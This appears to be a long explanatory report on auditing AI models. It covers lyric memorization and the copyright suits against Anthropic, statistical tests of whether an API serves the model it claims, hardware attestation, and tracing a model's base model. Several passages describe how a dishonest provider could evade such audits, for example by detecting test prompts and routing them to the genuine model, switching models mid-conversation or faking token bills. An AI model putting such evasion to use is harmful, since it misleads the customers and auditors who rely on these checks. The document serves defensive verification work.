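This reasoning only works if the text was not in the model's input. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how six models handle copyrighted text that a user supplies. The prompts contained extracts of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, some with a copyright notice, and asked the models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate them. Some of the 43,200 queries used material from books published after 2022, some of which the models had probably never seen in training.

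The models mostly complied. When asked to repeat or extract text, they scored between 50% and 86% on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, even when told the text was copyrighted. Xu and colleagues also give an example of a model refusing a direct request for a copyrighted text but complying once the text is in the prompt. Copying from a prompt requires no memorization, so such an answer shows nothing about the training data.

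In an app, a web search, an uploaded file or a stored memory may add lyrics to the input without the user pasting them. A tester who wants evidence about the weights should therefore use the API with no tools, start a new conversation, supply at most a short opening, and count only the text that the model adds to it.

Even a clean result does not show where the model learned the words. The same lyrics may appear on dozens of lyric sites, in fan forums and in books. Barbero and colleagues found that models can also memorize text from post-training. In their lawsuit, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege that Anthropic scraped lyrics from sites such as Musixmatch and LyricFind, according to Fortune (2026). If Claude recited one of their songs, that would show it had memorized the words, but not that they came from either site. If Claude repeated a transcription error that appears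 on only one site, that would be better evidence of the source.

### What a failure to recite shows

A model may fail to reproduce a text it has learned quite well. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Its chance of sampling 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a tester would expect about one exact continuation in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, the chance rises to about 60%. If the server always chose the most likely token, the model would produce the passage every time in either case.

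An exact-match test counts a single changed word as a failure, which is one reason to use a measure that tolerates small errors, such as nv-recall. Log-probabilities would show directly how strongly the model predicts the passage. Over 50 tokens, a probability of 0.9 per token gives a total log-probability of about −5.3, compared with −34.7 for 0.5 per token. But Ahmed and colleagues had to work without log-probabilities.

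Post-training can also lower the probability of a recitation without removing the text. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, some memorized book passages survived it.

Even if a tester could establish that the model had not memorized a text, the text could still have been in the training data, because models memorize only some of what they train on. If a song appeared once among trillions of tokens, the model might have kept only its theme or nothing at all. To show that a text was never in the data, an outsider would usually need access to the data itself.

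### The court cases

The music publishers' first case against Anthropic now covers 499 songs. As evidence, they presented outputs in which Claude recited lyrics to songs such as "Gimme Shelter", "God Only Knows" and "American Pie", Music Business Worldwide reports. In January 2025, the court approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics. Anthropic said that Claude was never meant to infringe copyright and that it already had safeguards, The Decoder reports. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

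In this dispute, "guardrails" could mean refusal training, instructions, filters or some combination. The publishers alleged that the guardrails detected requests for their lyrics and notified Anthropic each time, which sounds more like a filter than a trained refusal. They argued that Anthropic must therefore have known about specific infringing outputs. Judge Eumi Lee's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) found this plausible enough for the case to proceed. Anthropic called the allegations "not true", but a judge must accept factual allegations at that stage, so the order is not a finding about how the guardrails worked. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 the publishers dropped the claims that depended on this argument.

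Both sides then asked Lee to decide whether training on the lyrics was fair use, an exception in US law that permits some copying without permission. Anthropic argues that the training was transformative and that the person who prompts Claude is responsible for any infringing output. It adds that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case. That may affect liability, but the outputs are still evidence of memorization, because unless the agents supplied the lyrics, the words most likely came from the weights.

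Lee heard the arguments on October 21, 2026, and did not rule that day. She appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing on October 30, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

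The same publishers filed a second case in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. They allege that Anthropic downloaded lyrics from pirate libraries and are seeking more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claim about Claude's outputs because the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the songs. It also asked her to dismiss a claim that it had removed copyright notices, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked her to dismiss one of the claims against him.

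Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4 Lee dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims about training or downloading, so the ruling probably left those in place. The missing examples weakened the legal claim about outputs, but they are weak evidence about the weights, because we would expect few examples either if Claude had not memorized the songs or if it had and the guardrails worked.

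Another music publisher, BMG, sued Anthropic in March 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic argues that all six of BMG's examples come from a 2023 investigation and cannot support a claim about later models with stronger guardrails. The old outputs are only indirect evidence about the newer models, which have different weights, but stronger guardrails do not show that those weights contain fewer lyrics. The hearing is set for February 24, 2027.

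Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* reports that they accuse the company of scraping and of "destructively scanning" printed music. They are asking for up to $150,000 for each song the court finds Anthropic infringed.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI in a Munich court over memorized song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the recited text and the version stored in the model's weights can infringe copyright. Under that reasoning, refusal training, instructions and filters could prevent an infringing output but would leave the infringing copy in the weights. The judgment was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

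## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A refusal or a recited lyric is evidence about a model only if that model produced it. Comparing the API's replies with those of a trusted copy can help check this, but replies can differ even when the provider is honest. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic.

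Testers collect many replies and compare their statistics. An equality test checks whether an endpoint's outputs come from the same distribution as a reference model's, while identification finds the known model whose outputs are most similar. A host that runs a quantized copy of Llama may fail an equality test against the original weights, even though identification correctly returns Llama. If the host serves a model the tester has never sampled, identification returns the most similar model the tester has sampled, which may be the one the host claims to serve.

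### How an equality test works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs only the returned text. The tester picks a set of prompts, such as 25 short Wikipedia passages for the model to continue, and samples about ten continuations of each from the reference weights and ten from the endpoint.

A function called a string kernel then measures how similar two continuations of the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel based on the Hamming distance. It lines up two strings and counts the positions where they match, so "cat" and "car" have two matches.

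The test combines these similarities into the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If x and x′ are two reference outputs, y and y′ are two endpoint outputs, k is the kernel and E is the average over pairs, then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

The first two terms measure how similar the outputs are within each source, and the last measures how similar they are across sources. If both sources have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

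Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour, and the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

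With a limited number of samples, even two identical models will rarely give an MMD² of exactly zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester mixes the two sets of outputs, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give an MMD² at least as large as the original. If 10 of the 1,000 do, the p-value is about 0.01, which means identical distributions would produce a difference at least this large in about one test in 100.

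In simulations with ten samples per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions of open models with a median probability of 77.4%. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between Llama models, where it detected about three in four swaps. With the Wikipedia prompts, it could usually detect even light fine-tuning on programming data, because the training had changed the model's behaviour on unrelated text.

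Gao and colleagues applied the test in the summer of 2024 to 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. Since hosts commonly use either full or 16-bit precision, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its text looked less varied than the reference's, which could come from different weights or from different sampling settings. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

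The audit is more than two years old, so its results for these endpoints are weak evidence of what hosts serve today. It showed that hosts of the same open-weight model could differ measurably, usually without telling customers why.

A later equality test, the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), requires the tester to run the reference model and read its token probabilities. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester draws one completion per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the reference model. The tester scores each completion based on how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the API runs the same model, its completion's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 reference scores, so over many prompts the positions should spread out evenly. If they cluster at one end, the distributions differ.

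### Identifying a model from one-word answers

To identify models, Parikh asked for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Most models tend to give the same few answers, but each also gives some unusual ones. A model that answers "petrichor" when most answer "lavender" will probably give that answer again.

Parikh sampled 94 models, normally eight times per question, and counted the answers. To identify an endpoint, each model gets a score for the answers the endpoint gave:

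score = sum of log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)).

Here n is how often the model gave that answer in the earlier samples, N is the number of samples for that question, and V is the number of distinct answers from all models plus one. The model with the highest score is the best match. Without the 0.1, a single answer that a model hadn't given in the earlier samples would rule it out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

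Suppose N is 8 and V is 20, and the endpoint gives an answer that model A gave five times and model B never gave. The fraction is 5.1/10 = 0.51 for A and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for B. This answer favours A by a factor of 51, which adds ln 51, or about 3.9 nats (units of natural logarithm), to A's lead. A second answer like it would raise the factor to 2,601.

With one answer to each of ten questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 54.5% of trials. With 40 questions it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random guessing. Parikh also queried ten of the models through another host under random code names. The method identified all ten using the full set of questions and eight using only the best 20.

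A system prompt changes some of a model's answers, which makes the model harder to identify, though the right model usually remains the nearest match. In tests on 14 of the models, "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and an invented persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Taking more samples recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 94% under the generic prompt and 91% under the persona.

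Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used even shorter answers. He asked 165 models in four languages for things like a random number, a colour or a coin flip, and compared how often they gave each answer. These frequencies can serve as a fingerprint because models have favourite "random" answers, a habit Jang and colleagues measured for numbers in GPT-4o. When checking whether an endpoint matched a claimed model, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where both error rates are equal, it wrongly accepted other models 7.3% of the time and wrongly rejected the right one 7.3% of the time.

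Bruckner's 7.3% and Parikh's 92.5% come from different tasks, but Parikh also tested a distance between answer frequencies, similar to Bruckner's, on his own data. With 40 answers, this distance identified 65% of models, while the likelihood score identified 92%. One answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution, but that answer can still be strong evidence if only one model tends to give it.

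### The OpenRouter audit of October 2026

On October 2, 2026, Parikh used the one-word questions to check third-party hosts on OpenRouter. He sent requests to each endpoint separately and could score 96 of them, covering 13 open models. The whole audit cost $7.20.

Of the 96 endpoints, 92 were identified as the model they claimed to serve. Parikh also used a kind of equality test to compare each endpoint's answers with those from other hosts of the same model. It flagged 22 endpoints, including all four that failed identification. The other 18 differed from the other hosts but were still closest to the claimed model.

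Some of those differences probably come from settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, can answer with or without reasoning first. It reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 endpoints, never at three, and on 38% of requests at one. A customer who switches hosts may therefore get noticeably different behaviour from the same weights.

The drop from 11 failures in 31 endpoints in 2024 to four in 96 in 2026 doesn't show that hosts have become more honest. The 2024 test could fail an endpoint for a small change in precision, while the 2026 identification test passes any endpoint whose nearest match is still the claimed model. The 22 flagged endpoints are a closer comparison, but Parikh compared hosts with each other rather than with the official weights, so that test would have missed quantization that every host had applied in the same way.

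The clearest failure was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 in similarity. It gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three attempts, and the token counts it billed matched Gemma's tokenizer. Parikh concluded that it was serving Gemma 4. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced those counts from its own records, and by October 20 it no longer listed the endpoint.

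On the day of the audit, Parikh also sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host, and four of them had token counts that matched those from the Gemma endpoint. Anyone who benchmarked "Llama 4 Maverick" through OpenRouter's default routing that day may have measured a mixture of two companies' models.

The other three failures are less clear. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other K2.5 endpoints when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the host had probably just turned reasoning off. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 looked most like a newer Mistral model in two of three runs. Mistral might have been serving the newer model under the old name, or added text might have changed the answers. The nearest match for an endpoint labeled DeepSeek V4 Flash changed from a Qwen model to a Grok model between runs, so neither identification is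 reliable.

The 92 successes have limits too. The method can only choose among the models Parikh had sampled, and he did not test whether it could recognise a model from outside the set. A host could also detect the published questions and send them to the genuine model.

### Why a rejection does not show changed weights

The main weakness of equality tests is that they compare everything that affects the output, while customers usually want to know only about the weights. Adding a system prompt, for example, changes the distribution of answers, so a tester who finds a real difference may wrongly accuse the provider of swapping models.

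In *AgentProv*, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Besides the single space, they gave the same five small open models two longer system prompts, and compared each model with itself running without a system prompt. The weights never changed, so every rejection wrongly indicated a different model. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected. LLMmap is a fingerprinting method that the researchers adapted into an equality test.

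| Added prompt | Model Equality Testing | RUT | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total of 15 | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) |

With only five models, none much above a billion parameters, the percentages are rough.

Added prompts can make a rejection much weaker evidence that an endpoint serves the wrong model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and the test rejects all of them. The other 900 serve the right model, but 270 of them add a prompt. Suppose the test wrongly rejects 67% of those with a prompt (about 181) and 5% of those without one (about 32). Of the roughly 313 rejected endpoints, only 100, or about 32%, would be serving the wrong model.

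Wang and colleagues designed AgentProv to be less sensitive to wording. It gives the model a task and several tools that could do it equally well, such as three differently named tools for creating a calendar event, and records which tool the model picks. The full test repeats 20 such tasks 50 times each and compares the frequencies with the reference model's. An added prompt can easily change how a model phrases a reply, but is less likely to change which calendar tool it picks. The test still distinguished all 630 possible pairs of 36 open models, as did Model Equality Testing and RUT.

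On nine third-party endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, RUT two and Model Equality Testing one. Only the hosts know what they were running, so outsiders can't tell which results were right. AgentProv may have correctly been unaffected by added prompts, or it may have missed changes such as quantization that affected the text but not the choice of tools.

All three tests rejected an endpoint for Mistral Nemo that showed no sign of added text. That is better evidence of a changed model than one failed text comparison, although an unusual sampling setting could also explain it. To make a convincing case against a host, a tester would need several kinds of evidence that agree, as Parikh had for the Gemma endpoint.

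### One name, several models

A provider could also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. If 10% of the replies come from another model, the overall statistics barely change because most of the text is genuine. AgentProv, for example, accepted a simulated endpoint where GPT-4o mini answered half the requests for GPT-4o.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, developed a test called IRIS for this case. They describe the outputs of such an endpoint as

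Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of the claimed model, R is that of the substitute and ε is the share of requests that the substitute answers. IRIS asks for short random strings, such as a series of digits, and counts "tells", which are replies that would be unusual for the claimed model.

If the substitute produces a tell half the time and the claimed model never does, a 10% share gives each request a 5% chance of producing one. Sixty requests then have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. In practice the claimed model sometimes produces tells too, so the tester has to allow for its normal rate. The share can then be estimated as

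ε = (f − a) / (q − a),

where f is the rate of tells from the endpoint, a is the claimed model's normal rate and q is the substitute's. If these were 20%, 2% and 62%, for instance, the substitute would be answering about 30% of requests.

When two models differ clearly, halving the substitute's share roughly doubles the number of requests needed to detect it. For close relatives that rarely produce tells, it can quadruple that number. In a simulation with 17 models on OpenRouter, IRIS distinguished 218 of the 272 ordered pairs well enough for an 80-request test. For these pairs, it caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Many of the remaining pairs were close relatives, which are likely substitutes because a customer would be slow to notice the change.

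Zhang and colleagues also compared hosts of the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and differences in serving software. This is another reason to interpret "different from the reference" cautiously, since almost every host differs by that standard.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these legitimate differences. The tester needs the claimed model's weights and uses them to measure how surprising each reply is under that model. The test then finds the sampling temperature that best explains the replies as a group. A host that uses a different temperature or adds a prompt tends to shift all its replies together, and this adjustment removes much of that shift. If a substitute model answers a few of the requests, those replies still look odd after the adjustment.

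Finally, the tester counts the replies that are more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. To set the threshold, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which include different temperatures, repetition penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt. An endpoint fails only if it returns more of these surprising replies than any of the configurations would normally produce.

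The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared honest. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When calibrated to tolerate the same range of configurations, neither Model Equality Testing nor RUT detected a 10% substitution. Making an equality test tolerate variation among honest endpoints can therefore leave it nearly unable to detect partial substitution.

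The *API-TAIL* test also misses some substitutions. In one setting, Qwen3.6-27B answered 10% of the requests for Qwen3.8-27B. The test never detected this when the older model came from its developer's platform, but detected it 69% of the time when the older model came from another host. The test also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT-6.

### Switching models during a conversation

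A reseller could also serve the genuine model at the start of a chat and switch to a cheaper one later. Later turns cost more because an API caller resends the whole conversation with every message, so the switch would still save a lot of money. Tian (2026) calculated in *Contagious Fingerprints* that switching after the fourth of eight turns would cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

Switching models partway through a conversation would be hard to notice, because a model that continues another model's conversation starts to imitate the earlier model's style. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their writing. It detected DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when Sonnet had written the first four turns. For Claude Haiku in place of Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

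Further experiments suggested that style was the cause. When another model paraphrased the earlier turns, much of the effect disappeared. When Tian had those turns rewritten in the style of a third model, the new replies became more like that model's instead. Very little of the text was copied word for word.

Chat history can also make a test reject an endpoint that serves the model it names. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in a new chat, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. Model Equality Testing rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials when it compared replies from long conversations with reference samples from new chats.

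Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the official model the same conversation. For each turn tested, the tester collects several replies from the official API and ranks the reseller's reply among them by how typical it is of the claimed model. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With four official replies, an honest reseller's reply would come last one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence and the test has to combine several.

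After four turns and 16 official replies, LINEUP caught 81% of substituted conversations, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The test uses ordinary messages, so a reseller cannot easily recognise it. Many other tests use questions that are easier to spot, such as those about identity or random numbers. A simple classifier trained on such questions recognised 98% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of real user requests. A dishonest reseller could use a classifier like this to send test questions to the genuine model.

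### Unofficial resellers

Substitution may be more common at "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often cheaply or in countries where the official API is unavailable. Researchers at CISPA in Germany and the University of Waterloo in Canada found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 山下 (2026) summarises the results in *ちまたの“格安GPT”、中身は偽物？*, an article on the Japanese site ITmedia.

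Eleven of the 24 endpoints did not match the claimed model's fingerprint. Some sold as GPT-5 or GPT-4o mini matched much cheaper open models, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In other cases, requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model produced answers like those of its non-reasoning model. As with Kimi K2.5, fingerprints alone may not distinguish a different model from a different reasoning setting.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, but its accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37% through all three resellers, compared with 83.82% through Google's official API. A fingerprint based on a few short answers can apparently miss a problem that makes longer or harder answers much worse. Researchers who rely on a reseller should therefore also compare its scores on their own task with those from the official API.

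### The allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

Most of these tests check whether a provider is secretly using a cheaper model. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that two Chinese AI companies had secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude, a competitor's model, partly to collect the answers as training data.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, forwarded requests to Claude and presented Claude's responses to users as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and that the vast majority of these requests went to Claude Opus.

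The allegation against DeepSeek is less specific. A heading reads that DeepSeek "serves Claude instead of its own models", but the text below it describes DeepSeek relaying requests to Claude and collecting the exchanges, without explicitly stating that users received Claude's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek looked for requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and relayed those from selected users to Opus.

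Anthropic also accused Xiaomi of running its users' conversations through Claude to create training data, but found no indication that Xiaomi had shown Claude's responses to users. In that case, Xiaomi's customers would have been talking to Xiaomi's own model, and Claude would have processed their conversations afterwards.

The number of affected requests is uncertain. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports more than 23 million user inputs from Moonshot and 12.1 million from DeepSeek. Anthropic gives these figures as the total scale of each company's distillation and says that Moonshot also collected Claude's reasoning in other ways, so they are not counts of customers' messages that Claude answered.

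Anthropic competes with both companies, and its evidence comes from its own investigation of traffic to Claude. Anthropic could see requests arriving, but it would find it harder to establish what users saw. An outsider with sufficiently detailed records of Kimi's replies from the period could compare them with outputs from Kimi's published weights and from Claude.

Outside checks reported in July 2026, two months before these allegations, addressed different questions. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) covered two researchers who investigated reports that Kimi tended to introduce itself as Claude, which, according to the headline, it no longer did. This finding neither supports nor rules out secret routing, because a model can pick up another's name from training data and a hidden instruction can make Claude call itself Kimi. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT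 in 64% of new conversations.

Also in July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3. Anthropic now alleges both that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs and that it sent Kimi's users to Claude, but evidence for one allegation is not evidence for the other.

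China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then began to investigate. Dellinger, citing The Information, reported on September 22 that the regulator had questioned executives from several Chinese AI companies before focusing on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The inquiry concerns whether users' data was exposed to Anthropic. It does not show that the allegations are true.

If DeepSeek did select requests from coding tools, one-word tests would probably have missed it, because DeepSeek's own model would have answered them. To detect this kind of routing, a tester would need to send realistic programming tasks through the same tools, from several accounts. A test today could not establish what happened in July. The allegations also affect evaluations of Kimi or DeepSeek run through the companies' own services at the time, because some of the results may have come from Claude.

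### Hardware attestation

All of these tests identify the model by its behaviour, so a provider can try to imitate that behaviour or recognise the test. In their study of model substitution, Cai and colleagues argue that software-only checks are unreliable. As Parikh notes, they propose trusted execution, in which special hardware certifies what it is running.

In a typical design, the provider loads the model and its serving software into a protected part of the processor. The hardware calculates a hash of the loaded data, a short code that changes if any of that data changes, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. This signed statement is called an attestation. For an open-weight model, the customer could calculate the expected hash from the published files and check that it matches the one in the attestation.

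A hash of the model, measured by the system that serves it, would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint. A quantized copy would have a different hash even if its answers were almost identical, and an honest provider could add a system prompt without appearing to have changed the weights. But the hash covers only what the system measures. If that includes the weights but not the system prompt or sampling settings, the provider can still change the prompt or settings without changing the hash.

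An attestation also has to be tied to each response. Otherwise a provider could keep one genuine, attested server for inspection and send customers' requests to another. The protected software could prevent this by signing each response together with the request. Customers would still need to trust the chip manufacturer and the hardware's security, and the provider would have to agree to take part.

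In principle, a provider could prove cryptographically that it had run the right computation, so users would not need to trust the hardware. But these proofs have been too slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

Customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 have no published weights to hash. The developer could publish a hash, which customers could use to check that a cloud partner was running the same weights, or that the weights had not changed since last month. They could not determine from the hash which base model the weights came from.

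## Tracing a model to the base model it was built on

A company can build a product on another developer's model without naming it. The original model's licence may forbid that use, and the product may inherit that model's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models do.

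An investigator cannot identify the base model from outputs alone if every conceivable model is a candidate, but usually the only candidates are the models that were available when the product came out. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | What could fake a match |
|---|---|---|
| The name a model gives | A few replies | A prompt, fine-tuning, or other models' text in the training data |
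| The knowledge cutoff it states | A few replies | An instruction or a trained answer |
| What it knows of dated events | Many replies, no search tool | Unrelated training text from the same period |
| Token counts | Billing records | Another model with the same tokenizer |
| Hidden width | Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Another model of the same width |
| Agreement with a candidate parent | Many replies from several models | Distillation or similar training data |
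| Similar weights | Both sets of weights | Very hard to fake, though a developer can disguise a real match |

### Names

A chatbot's name often comes from its prompt. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) shows that the official chat template for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" whenever the caller sends no system prompt. If a company fine-tunes Qwen2.5 and keeps this template, its model will probably call itself Qwen. The model will probably use a different name if the company puts one in that sentence, even though the base model is the same.

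Developers can also teach a model a name by fine-tuning it on examples that answer "Who are you?". And a model can pick up a name from other chatbots' replies in its training text, which may be why DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in most of Tian's new conversations.

The name a model gives for itself is better evidence when it contradicts the provider's claim and other hosts' copies of the claimed model don't give the same name. The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick usually gave its name as Gemma 4, while Maverick endpoints from two other hosts mentioned Llama and Meta every time. Parikh still wanted evidence that didn't depend on the model's description of itself.

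### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends. The true date would help narrow down the base model, but a chatbot may repeat a date from its prompt. The ChatGPT prompt that Dejan published gives GPT-5's cutoff as June 2024, while OpenAI's documentation gives September 30, 2024. If the published prompt is genuine, users who asked ChatGPT for its cutoff probably received a date about three months too early.

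Asking about dated events works better because the answers depend on what the model has learned. The tester picks events spread over several years, such as minor election results, and asks about them through an API with no search tool. The answers should be hard to guess from earlier facts. With four options per question, guessing gets about 25% right. If a model gets 80% right for 2023, 60% for early 2024 and 25% from July 2024 onwards, most of its training text probably ends around the middle of 2024.

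The estimated training cutoff tends to be too early because people keep writing about an event for years. Training text that ends in June contains much less about that May than about May of the previous year.

Training after the original pretraining can make the estimated cutoff date too late. Example conversations written a year after pretraining may mention newer events, and a newer teacher model can pass on newer facts through distillation. A developer can also continue pretraining on newer text. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, so questions about recent software might give a later date for Composer 2 than for the model it was built on. Questions about obscure events from many fields are a better guide to the original cutoff, because later training is less likely to cover them.

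Post-training can also hide knowledge. A model trained to give June as its knowledge cutoff may decline a question about July that it could have answered.

Even an accurate cutoff is more useful for ruling out a candidate than for confirming one, because many unrelated models have training text from the same period. If a chatbot can correctly answer questions about obscure events from the whole year after a candidate's training text ended, it is unlikely to be that candidate with a little fine-tuning.

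### Tokenizers

Developers choose a tokenizer before pretraining, during which the network learns a separate list of numbers for each token. Switching to another tokenizer would mean relearning many of these lists, so post-training rarely changes the tokenizer much.

Callers can test a tokenizer without seeing it by checking how many input tokens the API bills. Long numbers, rare characters and less common languages are useful test strings because tokenizers split them differently. In the Maverick case, even three ordinary messages were enough. The table gives the input tokens billed for each.

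| Endpoint | Question about the date | Request to quote its instructions | Question about its name and maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold as Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 43 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B from other hosts | 20 | 43 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick from other hosts | 15 | 40 | 21 |

A hidden prefix could not explain these numbers, because it would add the same number of tokens to every message. The suspect endpoint billed 5 more tokens than genuine Maverick for the first message and 3 more for each of the others. Subtracting one message's token count from another's on the same endpoint removes the effect of any fixed prefix. The second message had 23 more tokens than the first on both Gemma and the suspect endpoint, and 25 more on genuine Maverick.

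A tokenizer's vocabulary may include tokens that hardly ever occur in the training text, and a model may misspell them or fail to repeat them. Fine-tuning data rarely contains them either, so a fine-tuned model may fail on the same tokens as its base model.

A matching tokenizer does not prove shared weights, because anyone can pretrain a new model with a published tokenizer, and developers reuse their own. Mistral's API billed Parikh's three messages as 21, 45 and 26 tokens for both Mistral Small 3.2 and the newer model that the endpoint's answers resembled, so Parikh couldn't tell from the bills which one was answering. A dishonest provider could also calculate its bills with another model's tokenizer. A mismatch is usually more informative than a match, because it makes descent from the candidate base model unlikely.

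### Log-probabilities and hidden width

Log-probabilities can reveal part of a network's shape. In its last step, a language model turns a list of d numbers, h, into a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

logits = W h,

where W is a matrix with one row per token and d columns. The number d is the model's hidden width. It may be a few thousand, while the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or more.

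Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the model's outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions, whatever prompts the caller sends. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 1, and W is the column (2, 1, −1). Every output is then a multiple of that column, so all the outputs lie on a single line. A prompt that gives h = 1 produces the logits (2, 1, −1), and one that gives h = 3 produces (6, 3, −3).

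To find d, the caller collects the logits for more than d prompts, puts each prompt's logits in a column of a matrix, and computes the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions the logits vary in. Log-probabilities work almost as well, because they are the logits minus a number that is the same for every token. Subtracting that number adds at most one dimension, which the caller can remove by subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others.

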